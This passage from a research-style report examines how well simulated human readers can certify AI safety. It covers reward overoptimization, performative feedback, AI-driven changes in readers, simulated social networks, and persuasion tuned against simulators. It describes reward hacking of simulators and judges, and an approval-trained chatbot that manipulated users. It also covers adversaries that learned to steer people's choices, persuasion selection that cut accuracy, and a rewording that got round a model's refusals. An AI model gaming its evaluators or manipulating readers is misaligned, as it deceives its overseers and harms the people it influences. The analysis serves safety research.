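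| Simulators | Predicted improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.58σ | 2.29σ |
| Five, half of the error variance shared | 4.10σ | 2.56σ |
| Five, independent errors | 3.55σ | 2.96σ |

Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, which would put them closer to the middle row or worse. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization. One of these is by Eisenstein and colleagues, and according to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Varying one simulator's behavior may also help. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1 got higher training rewards than one trained at 1.0, but did worse when a different model simulated the user.

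Limiting optimization keeps texts closer to those on which the developer tested the simulator, but it also gives up some real improvement. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early and didn't give a better gold score at any given divergence. The developer still needs some measure of true quality to choose the stopping point.

A held-out simulator, not used in training or filtering, can provide such a measure. If its errors are independent of the first simulator's, it predicts an average improvement of 2.29σ for the chosen draft, which is correct. If the two simulators share half of their error variance, it predicts 3.44σ, which is still about 50% too high.

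The experiments by Suh and colleagues show the value and limits of this check. When role-playing models took the user's part, the assistants trained with other role-playing models often scored close to the best assistant. Tests with a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations, showed a larger gap in favor of the assistant that people preferred. But in those tests the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model also scored 73.0, compared with 61.1 for the original assistant, although people had no clear preference between those two. One likely reason is that the tests used a new simulated user but kept the AI judges that had scored conversations during training.

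This makes one of the results in *MIMESIS* harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues built a simulator with 9 billion parameters and found that agents trained with it scored higher than agents trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine held-out simulators, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Five of the nine were general-purpose assistants playing users, the kind of simulator that had made their customer-service agent look too successful. The consistency is promising, but they didn't test the trained agents on people.

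Fresh human data can correct errors that optimization has exposed. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a new reward model on current outputs in each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Retraining also doesn't remove the part of the overestimate that comes from independent noise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

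The same approach helps in building simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulator that learns to fool a second model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. When the researchers trained the second model only once, the simulator exploited its flaws and became easier to distinguish from people. Retraining the second model as the simulator trained prevented this.

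The most useful human data for a safety case comes from people reading the selected texts, because their responses include any error the selection introduced. It is also the most expensive, since each retrained assistant needs a new trial with thousands of patients. Selecting on human results introduces the same kind of error. If a developer tests 20 versions on patients and keeps the one with the fewest bad reactions, some of its advantage is luck, so that version needs another trial with new patients.

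## Do fitted models stay valid as AI changes its readers?

Developers fit a simulator to people who have not yet used the assistant it will help certify. As those people gain experience with the assistant, the patterns in the old data may stop holding. This could happen even if the simulator was perfect for every text on the day of release, so this problem is separate from the errors caused by selecting texts.

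Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that historical patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy. People's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change those patterns. For example, firms may have produced more when prices rose unexpectedly. If a government then raises prices every year, firms come to expect the increases and stop producing more in response.

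The same could happen with the worried patient. Suppose patients in the old data calmed down when told that a side effect was harmless, because their doctors said so only after checking. If an assistant tells every patient this, patients will learn that it means little, but the simulator will still predict that it calms them.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this kind of feedback. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. When the model is a simulator of readers, θ describes the simulator, which affects people indirectly through the assistant it helps to approve.

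The usual response to changing data is to refit the model, deploy it, collect new data and refit again. A model is performatively stable if refitting would leave it unchanged:

θ* minimizes the average loss on data drawn from D(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

L < γ/β

The sensitivity L limits how far the data can move per unit change in the parameters. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most Lβ/γ, which is less than 1 when L < γ/β. If L reaches γ/β, refitting can fail to converge.

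Suppose a simulator has one parameter, θ, the predicted share of patients who check the assistant's advice with a pharmacist. When θ is high, the developer sends fewer reminders to check, so fewer patients do. Let the true share be 0.8 − 0.5θ. Before release, 80% of patients checked, so the developer starts with θ = 0.8, and the true share falls to 0.4. After refitting to 0.4, the developer sends more reminders and the share rises to 0.6. Later rounds give 0.5, then 0.55, and the share settles near 0.53. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and L is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to that final value. If the true share were 0.8 − θ, L would be 1, and the share would keep alternating between 0 and 0.8.

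The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Readers who learn violate this assumption, because people who have used an assistant for a year may react differently from new users. Neural networks generally fail the theorem's condition on the loss, because their loss is not strongly convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

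### Why a stable model may be unsafe

In the pharmacist example, the stable simulator accurately predicts that 47% of patients act on the advice without checking it. If safety requires 70% to check, the service is unsafe even though refitting has made the simulator accurate. A verifier could use the simulator's prediction to reject the assistant. The developer would then have to change the assistant, which would change the readers' behavior again.

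A stable model doesn't necessarily predict well, even as measured by the loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss after deployment of any available model. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1 and each refit multiplies it by 0.75, so that it approaches zero. The average loss after deployment is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Each refit therefore raises the loss after deployment, even though it minimizes the loss on the latest data. In the paper's example, this happens whenever L is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which refitting reliably converges.

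A prediction can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Suppose a simulator predicts that older patients ignore advice to call a pharmacist, so the developer stops giving them that advice. Few of them call, and the prediction looks accurate, although many would have called if asked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical prediction model can still distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk patients after deployment while harming a group of patients. A model can also lose accuracy because doctors used it to prevent the outcomes it predicted. A developer who monitors only accuracy would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

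### Evidence that readers change

The best population-scale evidence concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), keeping only unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favored, they used other words with similar histories to estimate how common it would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, as newer models appeared and people came to recognize the word as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than estimated.

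Speakers may have picked up these words from one another, but an experiment by the same team shows that people can also pick up words directly from a chatbot. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. The delay was short and the change harmless, but a model that treats each message as the first a person has read would not capture this effect.

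Errors can pass to people in the same way. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the network's judgment. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before the interaction, 56.3% during it, and 61.4% in its last block. People who saw other people's judgments instead did not become more biased. The paper's experiments had 1,401 participants in total, but this comparison used about 50 per group, and its task is far removed from medical advice.

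Two month-long trials studied ordinary conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine combinations of topic and text or voice, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial (regression coefficients of 0.03 and 0.10). But participants chose how long to chat, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes could be seasonal.

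In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of repeated use. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, while 1,506 others had a single conversation. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones. However, much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A simulator fitted to first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people go on enjoying a warm assistant and underestimate how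 attached they become.

Attitudes to AI and dependence on it can also change in different directions over a longer period. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults for about 14 months. Self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 out of 5 and negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Trust also has several parts. In the three-wave study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable but grew less confident that it kept their data safe. A reader model with a single number for trust could not represent both changes.

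The table shows how such changes would affect a simulator fitted to first-time readers. "Too optimistic" means that real harm would exceed the prediction.

| Change in readers | Likely error |
|---|---|
| They absorb an assistant's systematic mistakes | Too optimistic |
| They become attached or dependent | Too optimistic |
| They learn from accurate advice | Too pessimistic |
| They become skeptical of everything the assistant writes | Too pessimistic about false claims, too optimistic about true warnings |

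Skepticism protects the worried patient against a false alarm about muscle damage, but it also weakens the advice not to stop the tablets without calling a doctor. Changes in readers can also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that persuasive effects shrank substantially within months, so a simulator that treated them as permanent would overestimate the harm from false claims. The study didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects.

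### When AI answers in place of people

AI can also corrupt the human data. Researchers recruit many participants through online platforms, and some of them ask a chatbot for answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes cases ranging from people who want help with their English to people who let an AI agent complete the whole study.

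Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of responses on the platform Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, in surveys with 250 participants in total. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no increase over more than three years, and 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted ones. Researchers approved 99.6% of these for payment. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which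 Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower, because all of them were regular ChatGPT users.

For most research, it is a small problem if 1% of answers come from AI. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that even 10% would shrink a treatment effect only from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. A safety proof requires more accuracy. If 1% of answers come from AI and nobody knows which, the measured probability of a set of responses can be wrong by up to 0.01. In the medicine example, the transfer bound required a model gap of at most 0.000025, and no amount of such data could confirm a gap that small.

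Chatbot-written answers in the study data are likely to make a simulator look too good. Suppose 80% of participants paste answers from a chatbot that never stops a medicine, and the other 20% stop one at the real rate of 1 in 500. The study would then measure a rate of 1 in 2,500, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. A simulator based on a similar language model would also match the contaminated answers better than it matches people.

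A few workers account for most of the assisted submissions, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies as well as checking individual answers. A developer could also run the most important tests in person, at a much higher cost.

### Expiry, monitoring and refitting

The simplest protection against changes in readers is to give the certificate an expiry date. Dalrymple and colleagues already propose deploying a system for a fixed time, and a certificate could likewise include the dates of its human data and the last day on which it applies. That day is hard to choose. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warm versions an average of 0.17 points less engaging with each session. The scale has 100 points, so the distribution of ratings moved by at least 0.0017 per session, which is 68 times the gap of 0.000025. If the simulator had to predict such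 ratings and ignored earlier conversations, its certificate would expire before the second conversation.

Monitoring can show when a certificate should end early, but it works much better for common responses than for rare ones. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of patients who call a pharmacist takes about 1,600 people before the change and 1,600 after, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. Detecting a rise in a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes 235,000 people in each group. A developer could watch the common response as a warning sign if its connection to the rare harm hasn't changed too.

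The developer also needs to know what caused a change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect drift that comes from a model's own predictions. Refitting the simulator may be enough if a news story has made patients more anxious. But if the assistant made them anxious, refitting leads to a revised assistant, which may change them again. The developer can help separate the two causes by using a comparison group with little exposure to the assistant, like the people who had only one conversation in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

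Refitting on a schedule involves a trade-off. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that deploying new models too often can shift the data so much that refitting fails to converge, while never deploying one rules out reaching a stable point. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents methods that need exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods with similarly weak assumptions, and that work even if a small change in the model causes a sudden change in the data. Fewer deployments would help with an assistant, since each one exposes patients to an untested version. But the methods only find a stable point, which isn't guaranteed to be safe.

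### Modeling readers who learn

Miller and colleagues propose modeling D(θ), so that the developer can predict how people will respond to a new model before deploying it. They prove that this works efficiently when the data shift linearly. To apply the method to readers, a developer would fit a model to people's reactions to several assistants, then choose an assistant while accounting for how it would change its readers.

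The reader model K can already represent learning, because it gives probabilities for the reader's next state as well as their next action. The state could include the number of earlier conversations, the mistakes the reader has noticed and how much they rely on the assistant. This follows many economists' response to the Lucas critique, which was to model the decisions behind a pattern instead of the pattern itself. The rule for how people lose trust after an error may stay the same while their level of trust changes, but the rule may also change, for instance once people have used AI since childhood.

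*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for measuring what such a model must predict. It separates what a person achieves with AI from the state the person is left in afterward, and compares that state with the one a different history would have produced. In one classroom experiment the paper reanalyzes, an AI tutor greatly improved students' practice scores but produced no detectable gain on a later exam taken without it. Similarly, a patient might make good decisions with the assistant's help but be no better at making them alone. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that long-term studies have measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep their ability to reason independently.

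Data for fitting these models are starting to appear. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 770 Italian adults in four weekly conversations with an AI model about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Participants reported their trust in language models before each conversation and any change of opinion after it, so a modeler can fit both a participant's reaction to one conversation and their state at the start of the next. However, 2,644 people registered, and the dataset includes only those who completed all four weeks and passed the quality checks. If some of the others left because they lost trust or patience, a model fitted to the dataset would underestimate how often readers give up on an assistant.

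## Can simulated societies predict how AI-generated text spreads?

Readers repeat, alter and argue about what they read. Suppose an assistant tells a patient "Some people on this drug report muscle pain", and the patient posts "This drug wrecks your muscles" in a patients' forum. Another member adds a story about a relative, and someone who has never used the assistant reads the thread and stops taking the drug. The verifier approved the assistant's message but did not check the patient's harmful rewording of it.

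In the reader model K, posting is an action, and each post becomes a text for other readers. A model of how text spreads therefore needs a K for every reader and a model of who sees which post. Who sees a post often depends on a recommender, the program that fills each person's feed. The assistant's developer usually doesn't control the recommender.

Matching how often each person takes each action isn't enough either. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a two-player example. Each player picks 0 or 1 at random, and player 1 then repeats that choice in a second round. If player 2 sees player 1's choice, a human player 2 copies it, while a simulated one does the opposite. The human and simulated player 2 both pick 1 half of the time, but seeing player 1's choice raises the chance that the players match from 50% to 100% for people and lowers it to zero in the simulation.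 A simulator of a society has to get people's responses to one another right, which a survey of isolated individuals doesn't test.

### How a simulated society runs

An agent-based model is a program in which many simulated individuals act and affect one another. In classical versions, the modeler writes the rules by hand. In 2023 Park and colleagues, who later built the interview-based agents, replaced the rules with a language model in *Generative Agents*. Their 25 agents lived in a small virtual town, each with a profile, a memory and daily plans. Crowd workers rated how believable the agents' interview answers were. News spread through the town plausibly, judged against general expectations rather than records from a real town.

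Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, scaled the idea up to a million agents on simulated versions of Twitter (now X) and Reddit. The Twitter version works as follows:

1. Each agent receives a name, a self-description and some past posts, taken from a real user or invented by a language model. A database records who follows whom.
2. At each step, which represents three minutes, the program activates some of the agents at random, based on how active each one is at that hour.
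3. The recommender picks posts for each active agent. Some come from accounts the agent follows, ranked by likes, and others match the agent's interests.
4. A language model reads the posts, the profile and the agent's memory, then chooses an action, such as reposting, commenting, following someone or doing nothing.
5. The database records the result, which changes what other agents see next.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of simulated agents and the accuracy of each one. In the million-agent run of OASIS, ordinary agents had only a 1% chance of being active at each step, and the run still took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. AgentSociety (2025) gives agents lasting identities, memories and relationships, and supports large social experiments, but the number of agents a platform can run doesn't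 indicate whether they behave like people.

### Comparisons with real events

Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. They tracked how many people took part, how long the chains of reposts grew and how many people shared at the same distance from the original post. The typical error was about 30%. The simulated chains were shorter than the real ones, which they attribute to their simplified recommender and user profiles. On simulated Reddit, agents were more likely than people to follow others. When a comment started with one dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes, whereas people tended to correct it with likes.

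In the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues invented four false news stories to match four true ones and found that the false ones led to more related posts. This result describes how copies of a small language model behaved, and nobody has measured how those eight stories would have spread among people.

*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer match between simulated and real reactions to one event, a leak concerning reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR, on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter. Its estimates of the total number of reposts, comments and other responses were off by 2% to 7%. A classical model that gives each social link a fixed chance of passing a post on was off by 62% on Twitter and 82% on RedNote.

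However, Liu and colleagues built their agents from the people who had taken part in the event, so the simulation already contained much of what it was meant to predict. Assuming that everyone in the data responded once would give a total within 14% of the real one on Weibo and within 17% on RedNote. Liu and colleagues also set the chance of seeing a post from a followed account to 100% on two platforms and 5.5% on Twitter. Someone forecasting a new event would have to know the participants and these settings beforehand.

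*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a simulation's predictions can depend on the network. Huang collected three hateful posts and one harmless entertainment post from Bluesky, along with the follower links among the people who reposted them. Even when every simulated user reposted everything they saw, the hateful posts reached only 8% to 24% of their real number of reposters through those links, while the harmless post reached 87%. Many people probably found the hateful posts through Bluesky's feeds, in which case even a perfectly accurate model of readers could not have predicted the posts' reach from the follower network alone.

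Huang also compared language-model agents with simpler methods. People with similar histories of engaging with hateful content tend to repost from one another. A hand-written rule reproduced this tendency best, but Huang had built the tendency into the rule. The agents matched the shape of the real spread more closely than the rules did, but a language model without individual profiles matched it more closely still. The agents' clear advantage was that they could tell hateful posts from harmless ones, which is impossible for a method that uses a fixed probability of sharing.

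The broadest test is the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which covers 30 classic experiments on groups. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, played the participants. A model's score is the share of runs in which the treatment effect had the right direction, minus the share in which it had the opposite direction. The best model scored 0.453. When asked to predict the direction without simulating anyone, it scored 0.847, though it may have memorized some of the published results. In the seven experiments on networks and communication, the category closest to the spread of text, the simulations averaged 0.011, so they produced the opposite direction almost as often as the right one. The simulations also did worse when more steps separated the treatment from the outcome.

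The subtitle of *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes simulating the world with 8.3 billion persona agents. Each is stored as a list of traits, such as age, region and tolerance for risk, and becomes an agent only when someone pairs it with a language model. The researchers ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks, enough to cover at most one record in 456,000. Agents answered surveys or tried out chatbots, websites and apps, but they did not pass texts to one another. The best-known accuracy figure, 91.5%, is the share of 400 trials in which an agent correctly showed or suppressed a trait it had been assigned. It doesn't measure agreement with real people who have that trait. The project's website describes simulation as a tool for exploration, not a replacement for real people.

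### How small errors grow

Suppose each reader passes a text on to R new readers on average. The first reader leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The closer R is to 1, the more a small error matters.

| R | Expected number of readers | Expected number if R is 0.03 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5.9 |
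| 0.95 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.97 | 33 | no limit |

The formula has no finite value at R = 1. In practice, the text spreads until no new readers are left or people lose interest.

A tiny error in the model of each reader can more than double the predicted number of readers. If every share reaches 100 new people, raising the probability that each reader shares from 0.0095 to 0.0098 raises R from 0.95 to 0.98 and the expected number of readers from 20 to 50. Claude Opus 5.5's average gap on new survey questions was about 110 times as large as this 0.0003 difference.

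The transfer bound weakens in the same way, because the simulated and real societies must match at every reader. In the medicine example, a gap of 0.000025 per message was small enough for one patient and twenty messages. If 1,000 people each read one post, the same gap allows a chance of up to 2.5% that at least one of them departs from the simulation, even with a perfect model of the feed. With 100,000 readers, the chance is up to 92%. One departure may be harmless, or it may be the post that starts a rumor.

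Errors compound less when a text spreads in short chains. For three hateful posts that Huang studied, 84% to 93% of reposts were linked directly to the original and no chain was longer than six steps, while the harmless post had a chain of 40 steps. Some of these direct links are guesses, because Huang linked a repost to the original whenever the person followed no earlier reposter. If the pattern is real, the reach of such posts depends mainly on how many people the platform shows them to. Three other, more openly confrontational hateful posts drew many critical responses and spread in chains of 24 to 38 steps. A modeler would need to know which kind of spread to expect before judging how accurate a simulator must be.

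### One language model behind every agent

As with digital twins, adding more agents doesn't remove errors that come from the habits of the one language model behind them. If each agent's tendency to repost is wrong by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the correlation between agents' errors is ρ = 0.5 and each agent's error has standard deviation σ, the average error of a million agents has a standard deviation of about 0.71σ, almost the same as for ten agents. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.001σ.

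Huang's pilot shows how a habit shared by all the simulated users can distort a simulated society. When Huang told the language model to play each user, its safety training led it to refuse to share hateful posts. Amplification was at most 5% for hateful content and 92% for harmless content. Huang reduced the refusals by asking instead for the probability that the described person would repost. Other habits are less obvious. The comments generated by Liu and colleagues were mostly supportive or neutral and missed some of the opposing views that real users had expressed. If a simulated society has too few skeptics, its users would challenge a false claim about a medicine less than real users would.

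Another problem is that simulated agents share a sensitivity to wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They wrote the same persona as prose, a list and a table. Changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but the same change made a difference of only 1 point in another model. Zheng and colleagues found that their best model's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 when they rephrased one shared instruction, whereas doubling the number of agents made no significant difference.

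Repeated runs can't reveal an error that every run shares. If one language model implies an R of 0.90 and another an R of 0.98, a thousand runs with the first would average close to 10 readers and a thousand with the second close to 50, each with a narrow confidence interval. Using several models would reveal this disagreement, but it wouldn't reveal errors that all the models share.

### Forecasts or possibilities?

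Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used language models in agent-based models. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some had a language model do the judging. About half included an objective comparison with outside evidence, but often the comparison didn't test the behavior being studied. For example, a study of how a feed algorithm affects users might check whether the generated posts resemble real ones in style, which is weak evidence of whether the simulation correctly predicts who shares what. The preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), adds that most of the studies relied on a single run.

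One reply is that classical agent-based models had the same problem. Larooij and Törnberg's own history of the field supports this. Modelers often made up the rules, other researchers could almost never reproduce the results, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) likewise traces the faults of the new simulations to long-standing problems in the old ones.

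The reply is fair to the researchers, but it doesn't make the forecasts any more reliable. The results of classical models were also easier to explain than most results of the new ones. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the early 1970s doesn't predict what happens in any particular city, but its rules are simple enough for a reader to see why segregation emerges. When a society of language models produces a rumor, the reason may be hard to find among billions of weights. The models were also trained on the social science literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may be reproduced from a published finding.

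Zhao and colleagues distinguish prediction from explanation. A barometer can forecast the weather without causing it, and people can trust it because they have compared many readings with the weather that followed. People could come to trust a simulated society by checking its predictions for a familiar kind of post on a familiar platform. Nobody has such a record for messages that a new assistant has yet to write. The largest cascades, which could do the most harm, are also the rarest, so they provide the fewest cases for checking predictions.

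For now, these simulations can suggest possible outcomes but can't provide the probabilities a safety proof needs. If an accurate warning turns into a rumor in a simulated forum, the developer can consider including that outcome in a set-valued model and look for it in real forums. The share of runs in which it happens is not an estimate of how often it would happen among people, and it could still happen among people even if it never happens in the simulation.

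A developer may be able to avoid forecasting the spread by keeping R far below 1. If records of real use showed that each reader of a private medical chat passes its content on to at most 0.1 others on average, the expected total number of readers would be at most 1.11. If the true limit were 50% higher, at 0.15, that total would be at most 1.18. The limit would also have to hold for versions that readers have altered, and people may share "This drug wrecks your muscles" far more readily than the sentence the assistant wrote.

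## Could an accurate simulator be used to manipulate people?

A program that predicts how readers will respond to a text can be used to block harmful messages or to find them. A developer can use it to reject messages that are likely to make a patient stop a medicine. Someone selling a rival treatment could run the same program on many messages and send the one most likely to make the patient stop. The seller's manipulation would be deliberate, unlike the manipulation that emerged when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot for users' approval.

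### Steering people's choices in games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a simulator to try to manipulate people. They fitted a small recurrent neural network to records of people playing a game, then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. They trained the adversary on the network because training it directly on people would have taken far too many games. New participants then played against the adversary.

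In one game, participants chose repeatedly between two squares, either of which might hold a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It tended to assign the other square's rewards on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose it, so participants saw few of them.

In another game, participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and did nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it didn't see the participants' responses. It moved more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people made more mistakes.

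In each of the third game's ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It paid back generously at first to build trust, then sharply reduced its repayments. Another version tried to make the two players' total earnings equal.

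| Game | People whose data trained the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time; an even split would be 50% |
| Key pressing | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investment, adversary maximizing its earnings | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than random repayments did |
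| Investment, adversary seeking equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

The stakes were tiny, at one cent per reward in the first game, and none of the games involved persuasive text. But the results show that a program can learn to influence people by practicing on a model of them, and that the model can be very simple, since the networks had at most ten units.

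The model had to resemble people. An adversary trained against a standard learning formula made that formula choose the target 73% of the time, but managed only 58% against the network fitted to human choices. The adversary trained against the human network reached 76.4% against the network and 70% against people, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over an even split. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people tested may have differed from those whose choices the network was fitted to. They also warn that an adversary can push a network into situations its training data doesn't cover, where its predictions may be poor.

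The same figures show that the network was far too inaccurate for a safety proof. Leaving sampling error aside, the transfer bound implies that a difference of 6.4 percentage points over 100 choices requires a model gap of at least 0.00066 per choice. This is 26 times the largest gap allowed in the medicine example.

### Selecting text by predicted persuasiveness

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with text. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with language models that were meant to change their minds about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

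In part of the work, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. This reward model is a narrow learned simulator that predicts only persuasion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

With openly available models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect. With more advanced models, selection added only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

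Selection also lowered the openly available models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, the main feature of persuasive conversations throughout the study. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people.

A simulator can also learn from what people do. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used records from Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the clicks and tested it on 2,892 later pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. It picked the more popular headline in 86.5% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5.5, when simply asked, did so in 72.1%. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter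 model scored 53.7%, little better than guessing. Even a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters beat every general-purpose model they tested.

These predictions are about existing headlines, and a program that wrote new ones to maximize the score might exploit the model's errors. The model also did less well at choosing the best of all the headlines for an article (typically about four), succeeding 46% of the time. No text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

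Studies from 2026 that tested optimized messages on people had mixed results. The evacuation program in *DiPS* did worst of three methods in simulation (63% success) but best with human participants (79%). Its lead among people was small. It persuaded them in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 of 54 for an ordinary language model, and none of the participants faced a real fire.

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote rebuttals of political narratives, such as one about Western aggression, to raise the scores an AI judge gave them. Two people then compared 360 pairs of drafts. They agreed with the judge about persuasiveness only when its scores for the two drafts were far apart, and agreed weakly or not at all about emotional engagement and how likely people were to share the text.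 After the researchers revised the prompts, people reliably noticed the improvement. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used simulated audiences, which it notes may not respond as people do.

### Why manipulation needs less accuracy than proof

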